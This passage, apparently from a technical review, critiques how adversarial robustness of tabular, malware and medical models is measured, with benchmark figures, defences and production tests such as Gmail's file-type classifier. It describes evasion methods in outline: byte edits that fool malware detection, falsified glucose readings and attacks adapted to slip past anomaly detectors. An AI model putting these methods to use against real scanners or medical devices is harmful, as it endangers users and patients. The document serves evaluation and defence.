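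Attacking only one class can distort the score. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues attack only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or loans that end in default. One of their loan models has a robust accuracy of 100% because it predicts that every borrower will default, even under attack, but it is wrong about the 80% who repay. Overall accuracy can instead hide a failure to detect a rare class. One of their botnet models never detects a botnet and is still 99.3% accurate, because only 0.7% of the traffic comes from botnets.

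The success rate also depends on how attempts are counted. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, reports success both per input and per attempt. If an attacker tries ten variants of each of 100 inputs, and exactly one variant works for 60 of those inputs, the success rate is 60% per input and 6% per attempt. The per-input rate is more relevant if the attacker can keep trying, and the per-attempt rate if a failed attempt gets the attacker caught. For models that may answer the same question differently each time, *JevAdvBench* (2026) sends each altered question three times and requires two wrong answers to count the attack as successful.

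### When a weak attack makes a model look safe

A low attack success rate can mean the model is robust or the attack is poor. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tried to distinguish the two by comparing attacks. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image models and allowed each attack 2,000 model calls per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. They also kept the best altered image each attack found, whereas many libraries return the last one.

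Researchers compare attacks over a range of perturbation limits because, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, an attack may do well at one limit and badly at another. A model's robustness can also depend on the limit. In *Tabular Bench*, one phishing-detection model keeps a robust accuracy of 91.8% under the standard limit of 0.5 but drops to zero at a limit of 5.

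For each attack, they plot robust accuracy against the limit ε. They also build a reference curve by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. An attack's optimality is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*)

where ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the limit at which the reference curve reaches zero, and A and A\* are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 1, A is 0.5 and A\* is 0.3, the optimality is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. The reference is only the best result so far, so a score of 100% wouldn't prove that no better attack exists.

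The same attack can score very differently in different software. In tests on small images under the L1 norm, APGD, an adaptive version of PGD, had an optimality of 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in ART. ART's version restarts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one, so ART's version used up its calls before it could try smaller perturbations. The comparison slightly disadvantages ART, since extra restarts may well help a tester who uses a single perturbation limit and has no cap on calls. The original code isn't always the best choice, though. On larger images it scored 36.2% and 39.1% under two other norms, while a library version with a different loss function scored 95.9% and 97%.

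Removing the limit on the perturbation can expose a broken image attack. The attack can then replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed. One attack in Foolbox succeeded on only 38% of images without the limit. This test doesn't work for tables with frozen fields, because a borrower who can change only the loan amount may have no way to change the decision.

No attack in the comparison reached 100% optimality, which is a good reason to combine several. Suppose one attack fools records 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools records 31 to 70. The average and the best single success rate are both 40%, but an attacker who can try both attacks will fool 70 records. A worst-case score should therefore count a record as safe only if it survives every attack.

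Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, show how much a second attack can change a robustness ranking. TabICL is a pretrained network that receives labelled example records along with each new record, so it needs no further training. On phishing data, its robust accuracy against the gradient attack CAPGD was 82.9%, the highest of the seven neural networks. Against CAA, which adds an evolutionary search, its robust accuracy was 20.2% and it ranked fourth. Lengthening that search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved the phishing robustness of both pretrained networks in the study.

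Even CAA can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. When it attacked a random forest for loans directly, the forest's robust accuracy was 27.5%. Djilani and colleagues then gave the forest altered loans that CAA had made to fool a neural network called VIME, and the forest's robust accuracy fell to 6.5%. Small edits often leave a forest's output unchanged, which probably gives a search little guidance. Testers can easily check a direct attack by trying examples made for other models, and they can add any successes to the worst-case score.

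### Adapting the attack to the defence

A defence can stop an attack that worked on the original model by disrupting its search, while leaving the model almost as easy to fool. Suppose a lender rounds incomes to the nearest 10,000 before scoring them. For an applicant who earns 43,000, a slightly higher or lower income gives the same score, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An applicant who knows about the rounding can still claim 46,000 and be scored as if they earned 50,000.

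An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. A search like URET's needs only outputs, so the tester can include the rounding in the function that the search queries. For a gradient attack, the tester needs to replace the rounding with a smooth substitute or use a different method. Dyrmishi and colleagues recommend testing both the defended and the undefended model. Simonetto and colleagues limited the defences in *Tabular Bench* to adversarial training and its variants, on the grounds that adaptive attacks had defeated the others.

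The attacker's goal may have to change too. *JevAdvBench* tests a service that acts on an answer only if the model is at least 80% confident in it. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes will often end with low confidence, so the threshold will look like an effective defence. An adaptive attack would continue until the model is confident enough in the wrong answer for the service to act on it. This usually takes more edits, as it did for Kulynych and colleagues' Twitter bots.

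The benchmark reports coverage and selective risk for this service. If 60 of 100 attacked answers pass the confidence check and 15 of those are wrong, the coverage is 60% and the selective risk is 25%. The other 40 answers do no direct harm, but someone has to deal with them, and an attacker may want to create that extra work.

### When impossible inputs count as successes

Attacks that ignore the domain's rules can distort a robustness score in either direction, depending on how the tester counts invalid records. Simonetto and colleagues count them as failed attacks. One of their loan models detects 68.3% of defaults both without an attack and under an unconstrained attack, so it looks perfectly robust, but it detects none under an attack that obeys the rules. If the tester counts invalid records as successful attacks instead, a model can look more vulnerable than it is.

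AURORA, Silva and colleagues' testing tool, takes a middle course by giving unrealistic records less weight. It includes five attacks, each with a version that seeks any change in the predicted label and one that seeks a chosen label. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need only the model's predicted label. ZOO estimates a gradient from the model's scores, while Carlini & Wagner uses the actual gradient. These four come from image research, and AURORA adds constrained versions of them that round whole-number fields and keep each categorical field to one category. A2PM, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, was designed for tabular data.

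The test used a CatBoost model, which combines many decision trees, and 1,000 records of network traffic. The model used four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. It was 99.3% accurate on unmodified records. The Carlini & Wagner attack couldn't run because it needs a gradient, which the model doesn't have. The table shows the attacks that aimed for any change in the model's prediction.

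| Attack | Median distance | Predictions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| HopSkipJump, unconstrained | 147.22 | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| Boundary Attack, constrained | 2.0 | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Boundary Attack, unconstrained | 147.22 | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| ZOO, either version | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The targeted attacks tried to get malicious traffic classified as harmless. They skipped the 263 records that the model already classified as harmless and attacked the other 737. The unconstrained Boundary Attack succeeded on all 737, so its success rate was 100%, while the misclassification rate over the full 1,000 records was 73.7%.

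### How AURORA's discount works

The distance D combines the change in the numerical features, after scaling, with the number of category columns that change. Replacing one category with another changes two columns, so it counts as 2. The threshold H is

H = 2C + Σ|median|

where C is the number of categorical features and the sum covers the scaled medians of the numerical ones. With two categorical features, the first part is 4, and the medians bring the total to 4.03. If x is the amount by which D exceeds H, the weight is

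- 1, if D is no more than H
- 1 − 0.9x/H, if x is between 0 and H
- H / (20(x − H/2)), if x is greater than H

For unconstrained HopSkipJump, x is 147.22 − 4.03 = 143.19, so the weight is

4.03 / (20 × (143.19 − 2.015)) ≈ 0.00143

and 81.8% × 0.00143 ≈ 0.12%.

This discount removes the absurd records from the result, but it is crude. The published figures are consistent with giving each attack a single weight based on its median distance. An attack that produced 400 realistic successes and 600 absurd ones would therefore get almost no credit for the 400, although a real attacker could use any of them.

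The discount can also miss impossible records. As Silva and colleagues describe it, AURORA penalizes invalid categories only when the distance already exceeds the threshold, so a nearby record that is partly TCP and partly UDP would keep its full weight. The threshold is also high enough for an attack to change both the protocol and the connection state without a discount. No rule links the two, so the attack could combine UDP with a connection reset, which exists only in TCP. The 42.9% for constrained HopSkipJump may therefore still include impossible traffic.

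However, a better attack may change more than 42.9% of predictions. AURORA applies its constraints to HopSkipJump's output only after the attack has finished, so the search can't try other changes if the constraints undo its progress. A2PM changed more than twice as many predictions and took 0.17 seconds, compared with 196 seconds for HopSkipJump.

The table lists a rate of 9.4% for constrained Boundary Attack before the discount and 10.2% after it. One of these figures must be wrong, because a weight can never exceed 1 and so the discount cannot raise the rate. The detailed results show 94 changed predictions out of 1,000, so 9.4% is correct.

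### What AURORA's score hides

The robustness score combines three percentages:

100 − (discounted success rate + discounted misclassification rate + deterioration) / 3

The success rate covers only attacks that aim for a chosen label. Deterioration is the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 99.3% to 11.3% is a deterioration of 88.6%. AURORA calculates the score once from each measure's average over all the attacks and once from its highest value.

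| Attacks | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, with A2PM | 65 | 13 |
| Unconstrained, without A2PM | 83 | 73 |

AURORA calls a model robust if it scores between 61 and 80, and not robust if it scores 20 or less. The same model therefore falls into both groups under the constrained attacks.

The average is high partly because it includes ZOO, which never changed a prediction. Recalculating the average from the published results gives about 66, close to the reported 65. Without ZOO, it falls to about 54, and the model's rating drops to "moderately robust". ZOO probably failed because a tiny change to an input usually leaves a tree model's output unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero. A tester could push the score towards 100 by adding more attacks that don't work.

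The worst-case score avoids this problem. The three highest values in the constrained set are 84.5%, 89.2% and 88.6%, which give a score of 13, compared with 73 for the unconstrained set. But all three values come from A2PM, which isn't in the unconstrained set, so the gap doesn't show the effect of the constraints alone. Without A2PM, the constrained score would be about 56. The worst-case score could also still overstate robustness, because it uses the best single attack for each measure instead of combining successes record by record.

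The 73 comes almost entirely from deterioration, which AURORA doesn't discount:

100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07) / 3 ≈ 73

When the discount reduces the other two measures to almost nothing, the score can't fall below about 67, even if the attack destroys the model's accuracy. AURORA would always rate such a model as robust. Discounting deterioration too would make this worse by raising the score to almost 100. Results on unrealistic records aren't evidence about realistic ones, however they are weighted, and Silva and colleagues present the score of 73 as an example of how the wrong attacks can mislead a user. It would be safer to report the number of valid successes for each attack, as Zeng and colleagues do in FraudBench. *TabAttackBench* (2025) also keeps success separate from how noticeable the changes are.

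### TabularBench and later tests

*Tabular Bench* (2024), which introduced the TabularBench benchmark, was the first large comparison of neural networks for tabular data under attacks that obey domain constraints. Simonetto and colleagues covered botnet detection, loan default, malware, phishing and survival in intensive care. They trained more than 200 models using five network designs, with and without adversarial training, and with and without artificial data. The table shows the share of loan defaults that each design, trained only on real data, detected before and after CAA.

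| Design | Standard training: before | Standard training: after | Adversarial training: before | Adversarial training: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The five designs detected defaults almost equally well before the attack, but only STG was robust to it without adversarial training. STG learns to ignore some features, which may leave an attacker fewer to exploit. Adversarial training greatly helped TabTransformer and RLN, but it made STG miss most defaults and TabNet miss all of them. The paper's statement that adversarial training improved robustness in every case is therefore wrong.

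Training on artificial data had mixed effects. CTGAN, a network that generates new records, gave the best results without an attack. No method was consistently the most robust, but the simplest, which mixes the fields of two real records from the same class, often was. The most robust loan model that didn't flag every loan as a default was an STG trained with CTGAN data and adversarial training. It still detected 81.2% of defaults under attack, but it classified only 50.5% of all loans correctly, whereas approving every loan would have been correct for about 80% of them.

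Djilani and colleagues later extended the comparison beyond these five designs, testing random forests, XGBoost and two pretrained networks on the loan, phishing and intensive-care data. STG remained the most robust on all three. XGBoost, the usual choice for tables, and the pretrained networks, the newest type of model, scored only about 10% on loans. Djilani and colleagues measured 63.6% for STG in intensive care, where *Tabular Bench* gives 50.3%. The lower figure is identical to the one for VIME, so it may be a copying error.

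The results on malware and botnets are less certain. Simonetto and colleagues describe all their malware models as completely robust, but CAA's evolutionary search ran for only 100 generations on records with thousands of features. That may be too few, since a longer search reduced one botnet model's robust accuracy to zero. Djilani and colleagues couldn't retest either dataset because both exceed the pretrained networks' limit of 500 features.

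## Using generated inputs to build defences

Adversarial training made two of the loan models in *Tabular Bench* robust and left two others missing most or all defaults. It is still the usual defence for tables. Dyrmishi and colleagues found it, or a variant of it, in 18 of the studies they reviewed. The standard version is a loop:

1. Take a batch of training records with their correct labels.
2. Attack each record, using the model as it currently stands.
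3. Adjust the model's weights to lower its loss on the attacked records, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack in step 2 approximates the inner maximum, and step 3 works on the outer minimum. The attack has to run again for every batch because the model keeps changing, and inputs that fooled it earlier may no longer do so. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that training this way typically takes 8 to 10 times as much computation. Some variants reduce this by generating the attacked inputs once and retraining on the enlarged dataset, or by starting the loop only after some ordinary training.

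Step 3 assumes that the original label is still correct. If an attack changes a reliable borrower's status to "unemployed" and the record keeps the label "repaid", the model learns to ignore unemployment.

### Training on feature vectors or on real names

Eykholt and colleagues got disappointing results when they trained their domain-name classifier on feature vectors generated by PGD. Training it on real domain names that URET had manipulated worked much better.

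| Training inputs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original names only | 92% | 19% |
| Feature vectors manipulated by PGD | 82% | 29% |
| Names manipulated by URET | 92% | 45% |

Training on manipulated names raised robust accuracy by 26 percentage points without reducing accuracy on ordinary names, but the model still misclassified more than half of the manipulated ones.

URET also generated the test names, which could inflate the gain. Eykholt and colleagues made the training names with beam search and the learned ranker, which they had trained against the original classifier. If they reused that ranker for the test without retraining it, the attack was tuned to the original classifier instead of the defended one, and 45% is too high. Brute force avoids this problem because it queries the current model. Starting from correctly classified names, brute force's success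 rate of 85% would leave an accuracy of 15%, while the ranker's 70% would leave 30%. The undefended model's 19% is closer to the brute-force figure, so the test may have used brute force.

The same kinds of edit produced both the training and test names. A malware writer who joined two dictionary words would be using a kind of edit that the training data did not include.

### Can impossible inputs teach a model anything?

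Valid manipulated inputs can be slow to generate. One attack on Windows malware needs about 45 seconds per program, while PGD alters a feature vector in 0.002 seconds. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues therefore tested whether quickly generated, unrealistic inputs could protect a model against realistic attacks. The table shows robust accuracy against the realistic attack in each row.

| Task and realistic attack | No defence | Trained on unrealistic inputs | Trained on realistic inputs |
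|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". DeepWordBug, the unrealistic alternative, changes single characters and produces "pKorly executed comedy". A proofreading tool filtered out 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7% of TextFooler's. Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings helped a little, but even generating four times as many didn't make it as effective as training on TextFooler's examples.

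The results for the text models also provide some evidence on whether testing with the training attack inflates the measured improvement. The researchers tested the models trained on TextFooler against PWWS, another attack that swaps synonyms. Robust accuracy rose by an average of 18 percentage points against each attack, so the protection carried over fully to PWWS. Because the two attacks are similar, this is little evidence of protection against other kinds of edits.

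For botnet detection, training on PGD's records defended the model as well as training on records from FENCE, an attack that keeps related traffic features consistent, even though none of PGD's records obeyed the domain's rules. Both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so training on either could teach the model to resist that change.

The 100% score covers only botnet records, so a model that labelled all traffic as botnet traffic would get the same score. Dyrmishi and colleagues report clean performance as AUROC, which does not depend on the model's decision threshold, so a rise in false alarms might not show up. FENCE also relies on gradients, and a long evolutionary search might still succeed, as it did against one of Simonetto and colleagues' botnet models.

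The malware results are the most discouraging for training data that takes little compute to generate. AIMED edits the program itself and runs each version in an isolated environment to check that it still works. Retraining on 1,500 programs altered this way raised robust accuracy by 19 percentage points. Retraining on MoEvA2's feature vectors, all of which satisfied the stated constraints, lowered it slightly, to 75.8%. Using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 made no difference.

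MoEvA2 changed only features that count how often each byte value occurs, whereas AIMED's edits also changed features describing the program's imports. On average, AIMED moved a program 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless program, while the feature-level attacks moved it about 2% of that distance. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of realism from that of the size of the changes. A developer can make a small batch of realistic examples and check whether the feature-level attack changes the same features by similar amounts. If it doesn't, generating more examples with it is unlikely to help.

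### Defences for fraud and loan models

FraudBench compares adversarial training with two simpler options on four financial datasets. The attack repaired each record and respected the mutability mask, except on CCFD, which has no rules to enforce. The scores are PR-AUC, so higher is better, and the no-attack column shows the undefended neural network's scores.

| Dataset | No attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
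|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card fraud | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS, online payment fraud | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club, loan default | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov, simulated card fraud | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Clipping pulls any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It could not stop this attack, which could move a value by only a tenth of a standard deviation. For example, a loan amount that rises from 1.0 to 1.1 standard deviations above average is left unchanged. But clipping does alter genuine extremes, such as unusually large payments, which can be a sign of fraud. That may be why scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were worse with clipping than with no defence.

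On the loan data, the adversarially trained model scored 0.316 under attack, slightly above the undefended model's 0.308 without one. The trained model also came out ahead in this comparison on IEEE-CIS. Either the extra training improved the model's ranking in general, or the attack no longer had much effect, or both. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested with the same attack, CAPGD, at the same strength. They leave broader comparisons with CAA and MoEvA2 to later work, so the 0.316 score is evidence only that the model resists ten steps of CAPGD.

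Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble, which includes the neural network, as a different model, not a defence. The ensemble did best on CCFD, whose test set has only about ten frauds. On IEEE-CIS, its score of 0.030 is no better than random ranking, which would score about 0.035 when 3.5% of payments are fraudulent.

### Changing the examples instead of the weights

Pretrained tabular networks such as TabICL and TabPFNv2 read each new record alongside a set of labelled records called the context, which held up to 10,000 records in these tests. Another defence is to make this context more robust without changing the network's weights.

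Djilani and colleagues call this adversarial in-context learning. They split the context into five parts. For each part in turn, they attack selected records while the network uses the other four parts as its context, then put the attacked records back with their original labels. They make up to 20 passes, starting each attack from the clean version of a record so that changes don't accumulate. They compare this with fine-tuning, which updates the weights with the usual training loop.

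The table gives TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on the class that an attacker would want to disguise. CAA is the stronger of the two attacks.

| Defence and training attack | Loans: CAPGD | Loans: CAA | Phishing: CAPGD | Phishing: CAA | Intensive care: CAPGD | Intensive care: CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 9.0% | 47.6% | 25.2% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| Context, CAPGD | 42.0% | 14.7% | 94.7% | 25.9% | 63.7% | 42.5% |
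| Context, CAA | 49.3% | 41.2% | 96.1% | 69.4% | 65.7% | 51.5% |
| Weights, CAPGD | 22.3% | 12.8% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% | 25.7% |
| Weights, CAA | 20.6% | 12.0% | 51.1% | 31.2% | 38.2% | 31.1% |

The phishing results show much more clearly than the text experiment how misleading it can be to test a defence with the same attack used to train it. A developer who used CAPGD for both would see robust accuracy double to 94.7% and might consider the problem nearly solved. Against CAA, the same defence gained less than one percentage point. This warning applies directly to FraudBench's loan result.

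Building the context with CAA gave real protection on all three tasks and lowered overall accuracy on clean records by at most about one percentage point. The attacker in these tests can see both the weights and the context. Djilani and colleagues state that changing the context beat fine-tuning in every case, but in their table, fine-tuning reached about 31% against CAA on phishing, while the context built with CAPGD reached only 25.9%. Fine-tuning may also have been at a disadvantage because its learning rate started at one millionth, which allows only tiny changes to the weights.

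The best conventional networks with adversarial training were still more robust. Against CAA, TabTransformer reached 69.9% on loans, STG 89.8% on phishing and RLN 66.6% in intensive care. But no single one of them is a safe choice across tasks, since STG does badly on loans after adversarial training.

### Detectors in front of a glucose model

A developer may not want to retrain a medical model, particularly if retraining makes it less accurate for ordinary patients. The alternative is a separate detector that inspects each input and holds back suspicious ones. Developers can judge the detector by its recall, the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks.

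In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy and colleagues used URET's glucose attack to decide which patients' data should train the detector. They attacked the model for all 12 patients in OhioT1DM and gave each moment a risk score:

R = S × (y − f)²

Here y is the model's prediction without the attack, f is its prediction under attack, and S is a weight for how dangerous the mistake is.

| True state → state predicted under attack | S |
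|---|---|
| Low → high | 64 |
| Normal → high | 32 |
| Low → normal | 16 |
| High → low | 8 |
| High → normal | 4 |
| Normal → low | 2 |

If the attack raises a prediction from 90 to 210 mg/dL, the score is 32 × 120² = 460,800. An equal rise from 65 to 185 scores twice as much because the patient's glucose was low. The researchers joined each patient's scores into a risk profile and grouped similar profiles. Three patients formed the less vulnerable group.

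They then trained three detectors on those three patients alone and compared them with detectors trained on all 12. The nearest-neighbour detector classifies a reading by its seven closest training examples. The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data, and MAD-GAN uses neural networks to learn what a normal series looks like.

| Detector | Change in recall | Change in precision |
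|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | +27.5% | −5% |
| One-class support vector machine | +16.8% | +7.5% |
| MAD-GAN | None (already 100%) | None |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 27.5% would raise a recall of 0.60 to about 0.77. Elnawawy and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The less vulnerable patients tend to have more readings in the normal range. A detector trained on someone whose glucose is often high learns to treat high readings as ordinary, so it misses false ones.

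The same reasoning suggests that a detector that has rarely seen high readings may raise a false alarm when another patient's glucose really is high, which is when that patient needs insulin. The researchers found similar detection rates for the patients left out of training, but that comparison doesn't cover false alarms.

The evidence is also limited to one attack algorithm and 12 patients. The researchers chose the severity weights themselves because they had no specialists to consult, and they didn't test whether other weights would produce different groups. MAD-GAN's perfect recall may be partly due to how abruptly the false readings jump. If so, a simple limit on the rate of change might do nearly as well.

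### What ROAST changes

*ROAST* extends the method to four attacks, five detectors and two intensive-care datasets, one for predicting deaths and one for predicting sepsis. It also adds attacked readings from the less vulnerable patients to the training data, a technique called outlier exposure. This is meant to keep the detector from learning too narrow a range of normal readings and raising false alarms.

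Elnawawy and colleagues also changed the risk score. They replaced the severity table with a weight taken from a regression, 10.78 for glucose, and multiplied it by the squared change in the reading instead of the squared change in the prediction. This avoids the need for clinical judgement, but mostly because the weight no longer affects the groups. The attack changes one measurement per dataset, so every patient's score in that dataset is multiplied by the same number. The score now measures how far the attack moved a patient's readings, whether or not the prediction changed. On OhioT1DM, it picked out the same three patients.

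Under URET's attack, recall rose by an average of 16.2% across nine combinations of dataset and detector. Recall for the support vector machine on the mortality data rose by 89.8%, and without that combination the average gain is about 7%. Under the fast gradient sign method, a simpler gradient attack, the average gain was 3.9%.

Precision held up in eight of the nine URET tests. The exception was the nearest-neighbour detector under the gradient attack, where precision fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so about six in ten alarms were false. The support vector machine's precision barely changed, from 0.537 to 0.539, but if half the test readings are attacks, that is hardly better than flagging readings at random.

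The settings may explain these weak figures. Four of the five detectors are set to expect that half of their training data is anomalous. That suits training data in which half the readings are attacks, but the researchers kept the setting for the baseline detectors, which train only on genuine readings. Those detectors therefore flag about half of all genuine readings. With a reading every five minutes, a patient would get around 144 false alarms a day. Beating such a baseline is a modest achievement. A fairer test would compare how many attacks each detector catches at the same number of false alarms per day.

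Training detectors on the less vulnerable patients worked better than training them on the same number of patients chosen at random, or on everyone's data with attacked readings added. Recall for the more vulnerable patients, averaged over all the datasets, attacks and detectors, rose from 0.65 to 0.71, close to the 0.72 for the patients in the training group. The choice of patients also carried over between attacks, with an average recall of 0.73 when the same attack was used to choose the patients and test the detector, and 0.71 when the attacks differed. PGD was the exception, with a recall of 0.62 compared with 0.65 for detectors trained on all patients with outlier exposure.

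*ROAST* cuts detector training time by 88% on average, but that figure excludes the time spent on the attacks needed to rank the patients. On the glucose data, those attacks take about 25 minutes per patient, or five hours for all 12. Training the support vector machine on three patients saves a little over seven minutes, so a developer would have to retrain it about 40 times to make up the five hours.

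### An attacker who knows about the detector

Neither glucose study tests an attacker who adapts to the detector. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, URET attacks only the prediction model. *ROAST*'s threat model explicitly assumes that the attacker doesn't know the detector exists. The recall figures therefore measure how often a detector catches an attacker who isn't trying to avoid it.

URET could supply the missing test with a custom scoring function:

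score(z) = L(F(z), y) − λ × a(z)

Here a(z) is the detector's anomaly score for the candidate z, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. The search would then favour false readings that mislead the model and still look normal. If the detector returns only an alarm, not a score, the search can discard every candidate that triggers one. The glucose limits would also have to change to allow a gradual rise.

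Dyrmishi and colleagues identify only one defence in their review as designed specifically for tables, and it has the same problem. It adds features that obey known formulas in every genuine record. An attack that ignores these formulas will usually violate them, but an attacker who knows them could use URET's dependency functions to satisfy them.

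## What toolkit tests show about deployed systems

Most of the attacks so far targeted models that researchers had trained or downloaded. Companies usually keep their models private and surround them with other checks, so how much we can learn from a toolkit result about a system in use depends on what the researchers attacked.

| Target of the attack | Example | What a success supports | What it leaves open |
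|---|---|---|---|
| A public model | URET on the mortgage models | This model makes errors under the permitted edits | Whether any lender's system would |
| A stand-in model | The public glucose model in place of DreaMed's | A model for this task can fail in this way | Whether the commercial model does |
| A commercial product, using inputs made for another model | Disguised malware on VirusTotal | The product missed these files on that day | Why it missed them, and whether other defences would have caught them |
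| The complete deployed system | A malicious PDF sent through Gmail | The attack worked on the system as it then was | How often it would work, and for how long |

### The malware transfer study

In URET's 2023 malware study, the attack transferred to commercial products. Eykholt and colleagues started with 93 malicious programs that an open-source detector had classified correctly. URET modified 38 of them (41%) so that they evaded the detector. Average detection on VirusTotal fell from 82% to 58%. If both figures refer to the same 38 programs, the average scanner caught about 31 before the edits and 22 afterwards, so the attack caused about nine additional misses from the original 93 programs.

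The sample is too small to say much about any single scanner. If a scanner catches 58% of the 38 files, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is roughly 42% to 74%. The files also aren't a random selection, because each had already fooled one detector. The lowest and highest detection rates, 6% and 91%, don't match any whole number of files out of 38, so some scanners probably didn't return a verdict on every file.

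A more serious problem is that VirusTotal combines different types of scanner. Some use machine learning, while others look for signatures, which are patterns from known malware. Almost any edit that alters the pattern can defeat a signature, without a search against a model. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also uploading the same programs with random permitted edits, but they report no such comparison. The fall from 82% to 58% may therefore partly reflect broken signatures.

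Results for six anonymous scanners vary widely. Recall fell by 2 to 44 percentage points. Precision stayed at 100% for two scanners and fell to between 60% and 77% for the other four. Precision falls below 100% only when a scanner flags harmless files, so the test must have included altered harmless programs, and four scanners flagged some of them as malware. Those scanners may have been reacting to the edits themselves.

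A defender who combines scanners would still catch most of these programs. At a detection rate of 58%, about 35 of the 60 scanners flag the average disguised program. Pierazzi and colleagues required only four VirusTotal flags to label an app as malware in their Android dataset.

The result is also at least three years old, and antivirus companies update their products constantly. According to a newer study, *Phantomware* (2026), attacks are more likely to transfer between detectors that use similar models and training data. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest using inputs made to fool neural networks. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, transferred better than attacks that refine an input over many steps, because the multi-step attacks fitted the original network too closely. The best transferability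 score was about 0.8. But these findings come from research models, so they don't show what commercial scanners would detect today.

### A test of Gmail's malware defences

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested Gmail's complete malware detection system. Gmail first checks attachments for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, a neural network called Magika and some simpler tools identify the file type, and Gmail passes the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, Gmail can send it to the wrong scanner.

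Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same version, so the researchers had white-box access to one part of a live product. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files in each of seven common formats, without breaking the format.

The evidence about Gmail as a whole comes from one malicious PDF, which the researchers sent to their own account with the Gmail team's permission. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners missed, and it also had to get past Gmail's other file-type checks. The recipient's computer then had to recognise the file as a PDF, which depended on the operating system. The test proves that an error by Magika could let malware through, but the attack's success rate against Gmail could be far below 90%.

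The same study measured how much less often an attack succeeds when it is built on a stand-in for the target model. The researchers trained new copies of Magika with the same design and similar data but different random starting values. With 10 changed bytes, an attack made for one copy fooled another only 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% for an attack made directly on the target. Attacks also transferred less well when the models differed in design or in how they read the file. The glucose stand-in may differ from DreaMed's algorithm in all these ways, and nobody tried the manipulated readings on the real app, so the transfer rate is unknown.

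A tester who sees a low transfer rate from one stand-in may overestimate the product's robustness. When the researchers trained many stand-ins and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate rose close to that of a direct attack.

Google has since changed the production model, so the 90% figure describes a version that Gmail no longer uses. The new version scrambles the input with a secret key, using one round of AES encryption, before the neural network processes it. Even with 512 stand-ins, an attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker who obtained the key and the model, or who could send a very large number of queries, might still succeed.

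### A survey of 20 medical devices

Outsiders rarely get this kind of access to a medical device. In the 2024 paper that includes the glucose attack, Elnawawy and colleagues instead used public documents to assess 20 devices. By late 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 521 AI-enabled devices in 15 medical fields. The sample covers 13 of these fields because the researchers couldn't find enough information on any dental or haematology device.

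The researchers identified the type of algorithm each device used and looked for a published attack on that type. They found one for each of the 20 devices and judged that a wrong output from eight of them could be fatal. They acknowledge that a published attack on a type of algorithm doesn't establish that a device using it is vulnerable.

Some of their matches between devices and published attacks are very loose. They had to guess the algorithm for six devices. For WellDoc BlueStar, a diabetes app that uses numerical data, they cite an attack on a model that detects eye disease in images. For Air Next, which measures breathing, they cite work on changing a single pixel in an image. Even if the algorithm is the same, the device's model will have learned from different data, and the device may reject or clean up the manipulated input. The attacker also needs a way to get that input into the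 device.

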